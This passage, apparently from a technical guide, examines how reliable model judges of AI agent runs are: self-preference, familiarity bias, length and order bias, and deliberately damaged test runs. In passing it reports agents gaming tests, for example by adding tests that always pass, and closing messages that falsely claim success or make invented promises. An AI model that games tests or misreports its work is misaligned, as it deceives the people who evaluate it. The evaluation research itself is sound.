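Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. They also had no human ratings of the summaries, so some of the preference may have been deserved. Asking a judge whether it wrote something is a poor test of recognition, because GPT-4 nearly always answered no when shown a single summary, even one it had written.

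The judge may instead favour text that is familiar, whoever wrote it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured familiarity by perplexity. A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each token a probability based on the ones before it. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

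Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the tokens in a text. Suppose a model gives four tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01 and their geometric mean is 0.316, so the perplexity is about 3.2. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, because it consists of tokens to which the model gave high probabilities.

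Wataoka and colleagues compared model judges with human voters on a dataset of 33,000 conversations, each with two chatbot answers. They could calculate perplexity for six of their eight judges. Most of the six tended to choose the answer with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people did. For most of them, it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer itself.

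GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference of the eight judges. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. The study couldn't test the familiarity explanation on GPT-4 because its perplexity was unavailable.

The gap between 94.5% and 42.5% may also exaggerate the bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs. The remaining 12% probably include many close calls where a neutral judge might also have chosen GPT-4's answer. Measuring how much of the gap is self-preference would require an unrelated judge's verdicts on the same pairs.

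Masking names does not remove either mechanism, because both work through the text. The judges in these two studies did not know who had written what, except in one side experiment with labels. The experiments with false labels showed that an explicit label can add its own bias, but removing the label does not change the agent's phrasing or habits.

If a judge is biased because it recognises its own writing, it should favour only its own work and perhaps that of closely related models. If it is biased because it prefers familiar text, any agent that writes like the judge will benefit, including one from another developer that was trained on the judge's output. Tools produce much of the text in an agent's run, which may weaken either effect, but the agent still writes the reasoning and the closing message.

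### Measuring the bias on agent runs

A high score from a judge in the agent's own model family doesn't prove self-preference, because the agent may simply be good. It helps to compare two judges' scores on the same runs, some by an agent from one judge's family and some by another agent.

| Judge | Agent from A's family | Other agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| B | 74 | 72 | 2 |

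Judge A gives its family's agent 6 points more than judge B does, but gives the other agent 2 points less. The difference of differences is

(80 − 74) − (70 − 72) = 6 − (−2) = 8

The subtraction removes any real difference in quality between the agents, because both judges saw the same work. It also removes a judge's general strictness if it lowers both agents' scores equally.

If the other agent comes from B's family, the 8 points could come from A favouring its relative, B favouring its own, or both. A third judge, C, from an unrelated family can separate the two biases. Suppose C gives the agents 75 and 70, a gap of 5. Judge A's gap is 5 points larger than C's and judge B's is 3 points smaller, so A favours its relative by 5 points and B favours its own by 3. This assumes that C is neutral, which developers can check by adding a judge from a fourth family or, better, by using reference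 labels.

Pass rates need more care than scores, because a lenient judge raises a weak agent's pass rate more than a strong agent's. Suppose judges A and B both pass 90% of real successes, but A passes 30% of real failures while B passes 10%, and these rates are the same for every agent. The agent from A's family succeeds on 40% of its tasks and the other agent on 80%.

| Judge | Agent from A's family | Other agent |
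|---|---|---|
| A | 54% | 78% |
| B | 42% | 74% |

The difference of differences is (54 − 42) − (78 − 74) = 8 points, the same as before, though neither judge favours either family. The agent from judge A's family fails more often, so it gains more from judge A's leniency. The same false result can arise if one family's agent attempted harder tasks.

Developers can avoid this problem by comparing the judges' false-pass rates on runs with reference labels. Here, judge A's false-pass rate is 20 points above judge B's for both agents, so the difference of differences is zero. Developers should compare the agents on tasks that both failed, because failures are harder to detect on some tasks than on others. They can then repeat the calculation for true-pass rates on tasks where both agents succeeded.

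Comparing two judges' false-pass rates on two agents takes many runs. With 100 failed runs from each agent and false-pass rates near 20%, each of the four rates has a standard error of 4 percentage points. If the four errors were independent, the difference of differences would have a standard error of 8 points. The real figure should be smaller because both judges grade the same runs, but a test on 30 failures will provide little evidence. Developers can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks, keeping each task's runs and verdicts together.

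### Studies of judges grading agents

*AgentLens*, a benchmark from the software company Explyt, assesses coding assistants on complete sessions with a simulated user. Explyt had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare sessions by two agents, one using each model, and judge which agent did better on each of five qualities. The judges picked different winners in 23% of 157 comparisons. In 18% of all comparisons, each judge preferred its own family's agent, and in 5% each preferred the other's.

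| Quality judged | Each judge chose its own family | Each judge chose the other family |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 11 | 0 |
| End result | 7 | 3 |
| Use of tools | 7 | 2 |
| Following instructions | 3 | 2 |
| Avoiding pitfalls | 1 | 0 |

Overall, 29 disagreements favoured the judges' own families and 7 went the other way. Half of that difference of 22 came from pleasantness, the most subjective quality. The split was 7 to 3 on the end result, which is what a claim about reliability mainly depends on. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

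Both judges preferred the GPT-5.5 agent on average, so the choice of judge did not change the winner. But the judges may not have been fully independent. Both relied mainly on written reviews of each session, and GPT-5.4 writes such reviews for the benchmark's leaderboard. If it also wrote the ones used here, both judges relied mainly on an OpenAI model's account of the work.

On the leaderboard, GPT-5.4 gave the GPT-5.5 agent 78 for its end results and the Sonnet agent 66, although the Sonnet agent passed the scripted checks in 26 of 32 sessions and the GPT-5.5 agent in 24. These scores are weak evidence of favouritism, because a difference of two sessions is small and the checks and the judge assess different things. GPT-5.4 also gave its highest mark, 94, to an agent using Claude Opus 4.7.

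*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) studied customer-service agents, which are closer to the shop's agents. It tested 25 configurations of 14 models on simulated retail and airline tasks and determined success mainly by checking the database. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also scored the conversations on a 7-point scale. GPT-5.5 was stricter by about 0.8 points overall, and the gap between the two judges was 0.75 points wider for Claude agents than for the rest. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were the judges, the gap was 0.67 points wider for Claude agents.

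The effect barely changed the overall ranking. The two main judges' rankings correlated at 0.92, and the Opus judge's ranking correlated at 0.94 with actual success. The effect matters more with a fixed pass mark, since an extra 0.75 points could lift a Claude agent over it.

Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that the Claude judge inflated the scores of Claude agents, but their data also fit a different explanation. This table gives the average rank (1 is best, 25 is worst) of three groups of agents, calculated from the ranks in the paper.

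| Agents | Opus 4.8 judge | GPT-5.5 judge | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Claude configurations | 7.7 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| Three OpenAI configurations | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| Two configurations of Qwen3-235B | 12.5 | 5.0 | 12.5 |

The Claude judge ranked Claude agents lower than their success rates would, and the GPT judge ranked them lower still. Both judges gave the top three places to OpenAI's agents. The GPT judge also ranked a Qwen model far higher than its success rate would. So the 0.75 points may come partly from GPT-5.5's preferences rather than from Claude favouring its own family. The judges scored quality of service as well as success, so some difference between their rankings and the database's is to be expected. The 0.75 points show only that the two judges treated Claude agents differently. A judge from a third family would have helped to explain why.

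Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, collected data that could test for this bias when judges assess individual steps. Judges from the GPT and Qwen families flagged errors in 225 runs by customer-service and coding agents, and experts then checked each flag. Some judges were from the agent's own family and some were from the other. However, the paper describes a GPT judge for a Qwen agent but no Qwen judge for the GPT agent, and a difference of differences needs all four combinations of judge and agent family.

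The experts in *Counsel* reviewed only what a judge had flagged. Their reviews show how often a judge's flags are correct, but a judge that favours its own model family might also fail to flag that family's errors, which these reviews would not detect. Researchers could find some of the missed errors by looking for confirmed errors that one judge flagged and another did not, but this would not reveal errors that every judge missed.

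Yan and Kjolstad (2026), in *TensorBench*, used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to check 1,393 coding runs for ways of gaming the tests, such as adding a test that passes whatever the code does. Two of the seven agents used the same models as the judges, so the study set a rule for which judge's verdict counted in those cases. The judges looked only for four specific patterns in the code changes and did not decide whether the code was correct, which left less room for a judge's preferences to affect the verdict.

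The overall rate of gaming was at most 1.5% for each of the five Claude and GPT agents, compared with 5.4% for the Gemini agent and 17.0% for the Qwen agent. The Gemini and Qwen agents were the only ones without a judge from their own model family. Self-preference could produce that pattern, but these two agents also had the lowest pass rates, and weaker agents writing poor tests could produce it too. The low rates also make comparisons between families unreliable. With 199 runs per agent, 1.5% is about three runs, so a difference of two or three verdicts could mean that one judge flagged an agent from its own family half as often as the other judge did.

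### Reasons to doubt a general bias

Self-preference can also be negative. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models as judges of answers to 100 single-turn requests. They used two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to find pairs of answers of nearly equal quality, and showed each judge the pairs in both orders. For each judge, they calculated how often it chose its own answer in both orders, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer in both orders when other models had written the pair.

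Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time, compared with a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time, compared with a baseline of 42%. Bias also varied among DeepSeek's models, from +0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to +0.02 for an earlier V3 model and −0.10 for DeepSeek-R1.

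The results therefore give little reason to assume that all judges in a family share one bias. They also don't show that Claude judges can safely grade Claude agents, because the other study found the opposite result on customer-service runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a judge in both studies, but the tasks and methods differed.

The method used by Yang and colleagues also has a weakness. GPT-5 and Gemini decided which answers were equally good, so the results depend on those two models' judgments. If they overrated Claude's answers, Claude would appear biased against itself even if it scored them correctly. In a check on 1,000 answers chosen to be hard to separate, human experts agreed with the models' classification of 79.8% of the pairs.

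Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, avoided this problem with a different calculation. He reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between two descriptions of a product, research paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a model. Each model judged text written by all five, including itself. Żatuchin estimated how much each writer's text appealed to judges in general and how strongly each judge favoured model-written text, then looked for an extra preference when the judge and the writer were the same model.

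Across 21,828 choices, the extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The data show no clear self-preference, though the study could easily have missed an effect below about 4 points. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and short descriptions are very different from agent runs. Żatuchin discloses that he runs a company whose business depends partly on whether models share the same taste.

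All five models strongly preferred model-written text, choosing GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, whereas people chose them only 36% of the time. Replacing a related judge with an unrelated one would not remove this shared bias. In a before-and-after study, it could favour the new agent if training has made its messages more like typical model prose.

A judge may also prefer its own answer because the answer is right. Żatuchin cites Chen, Wei and colleagues, who found that most self-preference among strong judges was justified on tasks with checkable answers. He also cites Roytburg and colleagues, who found that only about half of previously reported cases survived a stricter statistical test. Other studies in his review did find family bias. Awuni and colleagues reported that judges scored models from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 points higher, though no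 judge scored its own output. Philipp and colleagues, who used physicians' judgments as the reference, found increases of 6.6 and 11.5 points within two families.

Agreement between an agent and a judge from the same model family is harmful when both are wrong. Suppose the shop's agent wrongly assumes that changing the address on an account also changes it on open orders. It will stop after updating record 5512 and tell the customer that both addresses have been changed. A judge from the same family may make the same assumption and pass the run. This has the same effect on the false-pass rate as favouring the family's style. Testing the judge on known failures would detect false passes from either cause, while comparing overall scores could confuse a justified preference with a biased one.

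The evidence suggests that judges' bias towards their own model family varies between judges and tasks. It is often a few points, and is sometimes absent or reversed, so a figure published for one judge is a poor basis for correcting another study's scores. A bias of a few points would matter little when one agent succeeds twice as often as another, but it could account for much of a modest gain from training.

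### Training an agent to resemble its judge

In a before-and-after study, both agents usually start from the same model. A judge from the same family may then be equally lenient with both, so much of its bias cancels when their scores are compared. The bias does not cancel if training makes the agent more like the judge.

The simplest way for an agent to come to resemble its judge is for developers to train a smaller model on the work of a strong model from the judge's family. The trained agent may pick up phrases, habits and assumptions that are familiar to the judge. An agent can also come to resemble the judge when a judge from that family chooses which runs to use as training examples.

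Li and colleagues call the resulting bias "preference leakage". According to Żatuchin's summary, they found that judges favoured models that inherit from them as well as models in their family. The familiarity explanation predicts the same result. If judges favour low-perplexity text regardless of its author, an agent can gain from learning to write like the judge even if the two have different developers.

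Suppose the shop's agent learns from a model in judge A's family, and training raises its true success rate from 40% to 50%. Judge C is unrelated to that family. Both judges pass 90% of real successes. Before training, both also pass 15% of failures. After training, A passes 27% of failures and C passes 17%.

| | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
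| Judge A | 45% | 58.5% | 13.5 points |
| Judge C | 45% | 53.5% | 8.5 points |

The improvement is real, but the related judge overstates it and the unrelated judge understates it. The 5-point disagreement is a warning sign, but it doesn't by itself show which judge is more accurate. On known failures, A's false-pass rate rose by 12 points and C's by 2, so A's leniency changed most.

If developers can read the judges' token probabilities, they can test the proposed mechanism by calculating each judge's perplexity on the text that each agent wrote, leaving out tool results and matching runs by task and outcome. A sharp fall in perplexity for the trained agent under judge A, with little change under judge C, would suggest that the agent has come to write like A. A fall under both judges might only mean that the agent now writes more predictable text. Perplexity doesn't measure how many verdicts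 changed, so developers would still need to compare false-pass rates.

*WorkFactory* avoided the most obvious conflict of interest by using a Gemini judge. A GLM judge would have been grading an imitation of its own model family.

### Choosing a judge or a panel

Developers should first list every model that shaped either agent: its base model, any model whose work it imitated, and any model that selected its training examples or supplied rewards. The list should also include any model that rewrote the runs for grading. A judge from a family with no models on the list is the best starting point. Some relationships will remain unknown because companies rarely disclose all their training data.

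A judge from the same model family as the agents can be more accurate than an unrelated one. If an unrelated judge passes 40% of failed runs from the agents before and after training, and a related judge passes 10% from both, the related judge will measure the gain more accurately. Developers should therefore test several candidate judges on labelled runs from both agents, and prefer one whose error rates are low and nearly the same for each.

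A panel of judges from different families can reduce bias only if its members make different errors. Suppose three judges each pass 20% of failed runs. A majority vote would pass 10.4% of those runs if the judges' errors were independent, but still 20% if they always made the same errors.

Real panels can be closer to the second case. Bodhwani and colleagues examined pairs of agents whose true success rates differed by less than 10 points. The Opus 4.8 judge scored the worse agent higher in 31% of these pairs, and so did the average of all four judges, because their errors were too similar to cancel out. The error rate fell to 14.8% when the researchers didn't rank agents with very close scores, but this left more than half of the pairs unranked.

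Requiring all three judges to pass a run would reduce false passes further, but it would also fail more successful runs. If each judge passes 90% of successful runs and their errors are independent, the panel would pass only 73% of them. Developers should set the voting rule before grading and test the panel as a whole on labelled runs, since its error rates can't be calculated from the individual judges' rates alone.

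Including one judge from each competing family doesn't guarantee that their biases cancel out. In the earlier example, judge A favoured its own family by 5 points and judge B favoured its own by 3. Averaging the two judges' scores gives 77 and 71, a gap of 6 points, compared with 5 from the neutral judge.

If judges are excluded only from grading models in their own family, different judges will grade different agents, and a difference in the judges' strictness could look like a difference in the agents' quality. The strictest and most lenient judges in *K-Bench* differed by nearly 27 points on the same runs, far more than most estimates of family bias. If a judge has to be excluded from grading one agent in a comparison, it should not grade the other agent either.

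Changing the form of the question can also help. Yang and colleagues had judges choose directly between answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, instead of scoring each answer separately, and took a majority vote. This reduced measured self-preference by an average of 31.5% among the most biased judges. For the shop's agent, the equivalent would be to ask separately whether record 5512 has the new address, whether record 8840 has it, and whether the closing message is true. The run passes only if all three answers are yes, so a majority vote would be the wrong way to combine them.

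Another option is to rewrite both agents' text in one style. Chen and colleagues, whose study Żatuchin also cites, found that this reduced self-preference by a third to a half. Rewriting may remove evidence from a run, and it can't correct an assumption that the judge and the agent share.

Developers should report the gain under each judge separately and state how each judge is related to the agents, because an average can hide a gain that appears only under the related judge. If there is little or no gain under unrelated judges, experts or a script should check the runs that the related judge passed and the others failed. They should also check a random sample of the runs on which all the judges agreed.

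## Length, order and missed errors in model judging

A judge can grade a run wrongly even if it is unrelated to the agent and can't identify which version produced the run. One cause is verbosity bias, a grader's tendency to favour longer text when the extra length adds nothing. In an agent's run, the extra length may be unnecessary steps, a long plan or a confident closing summary, all of which can look like diligence. The shop's new agent retries failed updates and rereads records, so its runs are longer than the old agent's. If the judge rewards length alone, its false-pass rate will rise for the new agent only, producing a false gain.

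### Length in chat evaluation

Researchers first tried to correct this bias in tests of chatbots. In AlpacaEval, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Its developers randomised the order of the answers but did not control for length, because they had found a similar bias in people.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured how much a model could gain by writing more. The baseline model scores 50% against its own answers by definition, but it scored 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

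To correct for this, they fitted a regression to the judge's choices:

log-odds of winning = θ + φ · tanh(d/σ) + ψ · γ

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, d is the difference in length between the two answers, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function makes very large differences count for little more than large ones. The last term accounts for the instruction's difficulty. Setting d to zero gives an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. With this correction, the baseline model's score varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

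The correction can give short answers too much credit. When Dubois and colleagues kept GPT-4's best answers and cut the rest to a few characters, its raw win rate was 3.7% but its corrected win rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to length. A safeguard reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the method also needs both long and short answers from every model. If a model always writes long answers, the regression has to extrapolate how its short ones would have done.

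### Extra steps and confident closings

Agents' closing messages seem to influence judges in a similar way. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, judges scored customer-service runs 0.27 to 0.36 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent used wording that suggested the task was complete, whether or not it was. The study also tested judges on AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps such as email and payments. The agents there write no closing message, so the judges read only the list of app calls. They tended to treat longer lists as evidence of success, although every run in that test had failed.

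Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, had judges choose the better of two runs and then examined their mistakes. When the available tools were no help with a task, judges often preferred an agent that made pointless tool calls to one that answered directly. After an error, they tended to reward any retry, even one that repeated the failed call exactly. Such a judge would be poorly suited to grading an agent trained to recover from errors. The paper doesn't report how often judges made either mistake.

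Long inputs can also cause errors in judges that have no preference for length. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy was fairly stable when the input was shorter than 4,000 tokens but fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. Accuracy fell most for judges that read both runs together, probably because they had twice as much to read.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that closing messages are the cause. Three judges assessed patches that 21 coding agents had written for 100 software problems. They saw each patch alone, with the agent's final message about that problem, and with the same agent's message about a different problem. If closing messages mislead judges, the judges should pass more of the failed patches when they also see the message about that problem.

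| Judge | Change in false-pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.5 points | −4.2 to +1.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.5 points | −2.8 to +1.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.6 points | −1.8 to +3.5 |

Li changed only the message, so this is better evidence about cause than the customer-service study, where runs with confident closings may have differed in other ways. One prompt in that study removed the closing message, and the judges still did badly. But a patch contains all the agent's work in a form the judge can read directly, while a judge of the address run has to compare record numbers across several steps. Closing messages may matter more when the evidence is harder to follow, which is a good reason for developers to test their own judge.

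### Damaging a run on purpose

Known failures, such as a correct address run with one record number changed, can test both human graders and model judges. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) takes a correct answer or run, makes a copy that is worse in a known way, and asks the judge to choose between them. The judge sees each pair in both orders and should always choose the original. The method needs no human labels, provided the original is correct.

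Here are the nine changes that KC proposes for agent runs, with invented examples from a correct version of the address run.

| Change to the copy | Example |
|---|---|
| Alter the value of an argument | Write to record 5512 instead of 8840 |
| Replace a tool with another from the same run | Read the order instead of updating it |
| Insert a call to a made-up tool | Call "sync_all_addresses" |
| Remove a required argument | Update the order without a record number |
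| Add a meaningless argument | Update the order with "colour = 7" |
| Remove an intermediate step | Leave out the search for the customer |
| Alter a tool's result | Change "Updated" to "Error" |
| Stop the run halfway | End after updating the account |
| Add repeated steps | Read both records three more times |

The last change tests for a bias towards longer runs. KC reports no results for any of the nine changes, so it doesn't show how often judges miss wrong arguments or invented tools, or how often they prefer padded runs.

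The reported results cover only written answers and one small judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B. When choosing between an original answer and a copy padded with repeated sentences, the judge chose the padded copy in 7.5% of cases in English, 17.5% in Arabic and Swahili, and 25% in Hindi. Each figure comes from 40 judgements of ten original answers, so 7.5% is three mistakes and 25% is ten. The paper also combines several measures into a reliability score, which is a poor guide to verbosity bias because it deducts nothing until the judge prefers padded answers more than half the time. Hindi had the highest reliability score even though the judge made the most padding mistakes in that language.

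A judge that always chose the shorter answer would get a perfect score on the padding test. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) tests models that judge answers about images and text. To guard against this problem, it pairs correct short answers with wrong long ones and correct long answers with wrong short ones. Developers can pair agent runs in the same way.

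Developers also need to check damaged runs before using them to test a pass/fail judge. If the database ignores the meaningless argument, the damaged run still succeeds and the judge should pass it. Editing only the written record can leave contradictions that make the damage too easy to spot.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) avoided such contradictions by changing one step and replaying the edited calls in a simulated refund desk. This produced 300 faulty runs, each with one of six faults, which were used alongside 100 correct ones. The judges had to label each run as faulty or correct.

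| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, shown only the request and reply | 61% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, told to check each step | 86% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to check each step | 99% | 100% |

The Llama judge caught nearly every fault because it flagged nearly everything. The share of faults caught therefore means little without the share of correct runs flagged. Mohammadi recommends comparing each faulty run with the correct run it came from:

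Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their originals flagged

For the three judges in the table, Δ was +16, +83 and −1 percentage points. The first figure is smaller than the 28 points implied by the table because the faulty runs came disproportionately from the kinds of request that this judge flagged even when nothing was wrong.

Four of the faults left the agent's reply unchanged: using the wrong tool, looking up an invented product code, skipping the eligibility check, and refunding the wrong amount. The judge that saw only the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these, depending on the fault, but it flagged the originals just as often because its input was identical. The judge that checked each step flagged all 200. When it saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, Δ on these faults fell from 100 points to 69, so detection depended on the judge's instructions as well as on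 what it saw.

Even the step-by-step judge caught only 9 of 50 runs in which the fault was an invented promise in the reply. The study used four promises, and the judge caught one of them every time but the other three only once in 42 runs. A judge can therefore check an agent's actions well and still pass a false closing message.

The perfect result on the other faults probably overstates the judge's ability. The correct runs all followed nearly the same six-step script, which makes a departure easy to notice. In 75 of the 200 faulty runs, the reply also stated a different refund from the one the agent had issued. Real agents take less predictable routes and make more than one mistake.

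### Defects in a working ordering agent

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied naturally occurring mistakes by an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand in English and Mandarin. The agent searches the menu, fills a cart and is supposed to place an order only after the customer confirms it. The researchers generated test conversations with five to nine customer messages each and compared the automated checks with a full human review.

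In one batch, people found nine recurring problems and the automated system caught two of them (22%, with a 95% interval of 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects, but the system marked none of the conversations as failing. The "one in five" in the paper's title comes from a pooled estimate of about 18%.

The system did best on defects visible in a single message, such as an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language. It missed most of those that required comparing several messages:

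- The agent placed an order without clear confirmation, or failed to place one after the customer confirmed it.
- It described items in the cart that the customer hadn't added.
- It stayed stuck in a handover to staff after the customer said "never mind".
- It lost track of which offer the customer was accepting.

These results provide less evidence about the model judge than the title suggests. The judge scored each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a note about a suspected bug. But separate software, which Zhang and colleagues call the gate, determined whether the conversation failed. It based this only on crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks, and did not use the judge's scores or notes.

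The judge wrote bug notes on 125 of 220 conversations. Of these, 114 described problems with confirmation or the cart, and the judge scored 113 of them under brand voice because the rubric had no suitable category. The gate did not fail any of the 220 conversations. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that the judge's observations were being wasted.

Their data don't show how many of those observations were right. The judge wrote notes on 57% of conversations, whereas two people who independently reviewed a sample of 80 found defects in 15 (19%) and 9 (11%). People miss defects too, but a gap that large suggests that many of the notes were false alarms. If the developers had connected the notes to the gate, they might have caught more defects but also blocked many good conversations.

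The same sample shows how agreement with people can hide missed errors. The two reviewers agreed on 90% of the conversations, but a judge that never found a defect would have agreed with one of them on 81% and with the other on 89%. A judge can also agree with people because both favour long answers. AlpacaEval's rankings already had a correlation of 0.94 with people's preferences when a model could nearly triple its score by switching from concise to detailed answers.

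### Order bias and the swap test

A judge comparing two runs may favour one because it comes first or because it comes second. This is called order bias or position bias. It doesn't arise within a pass/fail verdict on a single run. To test for it, developers have the judge compare each pair twice, swapping the order the second time. Here are invented results for 100 pairs, each with one run by the shop's old agent and one by its new agent.

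| Choice when the new agent's run is first | Choice when the old agent's run is first | Pairs | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | New | 40 | Consistent, new agent wins |
| Old | Old | 25 | Consistent, old agent wins |
| New | Old | 30 | Reversed, first run wins both times |
| Old | New | 5 | Reversed, second run wins both times |

The new agent would win 70% of the comparisons if the developers always put its run first, and 45% if they always put it second. Averaging the two gives 57.5%, and so does counting each pair whose verdict changed with the order as a tie worth half a win. Random ordering would give the same figure on average, but the developers wouldn't learn that 35 of the 100 verdicts depended on the order.

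Judges sometimes change their verdict on identical material, so not every reversal is order bias. When Li had the three judges assess the same patches again later, about 8% to 12% of the verdicts changed. Random changes should favor the first and second runs about equally often, so the split of 30 to 5 in the table points to a real preference for the first run. In the BabelJudge results, the judge gave the same verdict in both orders for only 48% to 67% of pairs, depending on the language, but its success rates in the two orders never differed by more than 9 points. Its reversals mostly cancelled out, which suggests it was often unsure rather than consistently drawn to one position.

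Developers should report how often a judge gives the same verdict in both orders, as well as its average accuracy. A judge that is right 70% of the time across both orders could be right in both orders on 70% of pairs and wrong in both on 30%. Another judge with the same average could be right in both orders on 40% of pairs and reverse its verdict on the other 60%. Swapping the order removes the second judge's reversals but can't correct the first judge's mistakes. A judge biased toward long runs will choose them in both orders and pass the swap test.

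### Testing whether length explains a gain

To find out whether a trained agent's gain comes from longer runs, developers can start by comparing runs of similar length. The runs should also have the same reference label, since the question is whether length changes the judge's mistakes. Suppose the shop's old and new agents each fail 120 of 200 tasks.

| Failed runs | Old agent: wrongly passed | New agent: wrongly passed |
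|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 steps | 9 of 90 (10%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| More than 10 steps | 9 of 30 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All | 18 of 120 (15%) | 28 of 120 (23%) |

The judge is equally likely to pass failures of similar length, whichever agent produced them. But the new agent has more long failures, so its overall false-pass rate is higher. If the judge passes 72 of each agent's 80 successes, the old agent scores 45% and the new one 50%, even though they succeeded equally often.

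This comparison works only if both agents have short and long runs. When training raises the average from 25 turns to 86, as in *WorkFactory*, there may be few runs of similar length to compare. The comparison also doesn't prove that length itself misled the judge, because long failed runs may come from harder tasks or contain errors that are difficult to find at any length.

Padding the runs helps separate these explanations. The developers take failed and successful runs from both agents, add steps that change nothing, such as reading the same record again, and have the judge grade the original and padded copies separately. If the judge passes 10% of the short failures but 25% of their padded copies, length alone is affecting its verdicts. If the rate stays at 10%, something else about the long runs is probably responsible. However, obvious repetition may fool a judge less than the plausible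 but useless checks a trained agent might make, so the developers should also shorten long runs by removing steps that made no difference. They can test the effect of closing messages by grading each run with and without its message.

With enough labelled runs, developers can examine length and the agent's version together in one regression:

log-odds of a pass = a + b · new + c · length + d · success

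Here "new" is 1 for the new agent and 0 for the old one, "success" is the reference label, and "length" is the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps, so c is the effect of doubling the length. If c is 0.5, doubling the length multiplies the odds of a pass by about 1.65, which would raise a failed run's chance of passing from 10% to about 15%. If b is clearly above zero, the judge is more likely to pass the new agent's runs than the old agent's runs of the same length and reference label, perhaps because of the new agent's style.

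Length may affect the judge's verdicts on failures more than on successes, so the developers should also fit the model to the failed runs alone, again resampling whole tasks to estimate the uncertainty. The labels must come from evidence that length doesn't influence, such as the database. If they come from human experts who also favour long runs, c will be too small.

The reference label is needed to tell whether a judge favours long answers or the long answers are better, and AlpacaEval's regression has none. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people want to compare models as if their answers were equally long. For agents, that assumption can remove a real improvement from the score.

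Suppose each of the shop's agents completes 70% of its tasks when it rereads both records before replying and 40% when it doesn't. The old agent rereads them on 20% of tasks and the new one on 80%, so their true success rates are 46% and 64%, a gain of 18 points. Checked runs are longer, so comparing runs of equal length would mostly compare checked runs with checked runs and unchecked runs with unchecked ones. The gain would disappear, even though 18 more customers in every hundred would have the right address on their orders. The developers should therefore use length to look for errors in the judge's verdicts, but not adjust for it when they calculate each agent's true success rate. If the extra steps make the agent slower or more expensive, they can report that separately.

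## Judges that use tools to check the work

An agent judge can look up a record, such as order 8840, instead of relying on the transcript, but it must then trust what it finds over anything else it has read.

You and colleagues define an agent judge by what it does before giving a verdict. It must carry out at least one check, such as running a query or re-examining an earlier finding, and use the result. Asking a model for the same overall score five times and taking a vote doesn't count. They write the process as a loop:

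aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ), oₜ = Ω(aₜ), sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ), ŷ = g(sₙ)

Here sₜ is the information the judge has so far, starting with the task and the run. The judge uses policy π to choose a check aₜ, the check returns a result oₜ, and u adds that result to the judge's information. After the last check, g turns all the information into the verdict ŷ. The policy can be a fixed checklist, or the judge can choose each check based on the previous result.

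### Checking a database migration

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) includes a record of an agent judge at work. The agent under test had to add 200 customers to a database with one bulk command, leave their fax numbers blank and assign them all to support representative 3. The judge could read the run and query the finished database.

| What the judge checked | What it found |
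|---|---|
| Number of new rows | 200 |
| Customer numbers | 60 to 259, continuing from the previous highest number, 59 |
| Fax field | Blank in all 200 rows |
| Support representative | Number 3 in all 200 rows |
| A few email addresses from the task | All present in the table |
| The agent's commands, as logged | One bulk command, as required |

The judge correctly passed the run, with a stated confidence of 0.99. It never had to rely on the agent's closing message.

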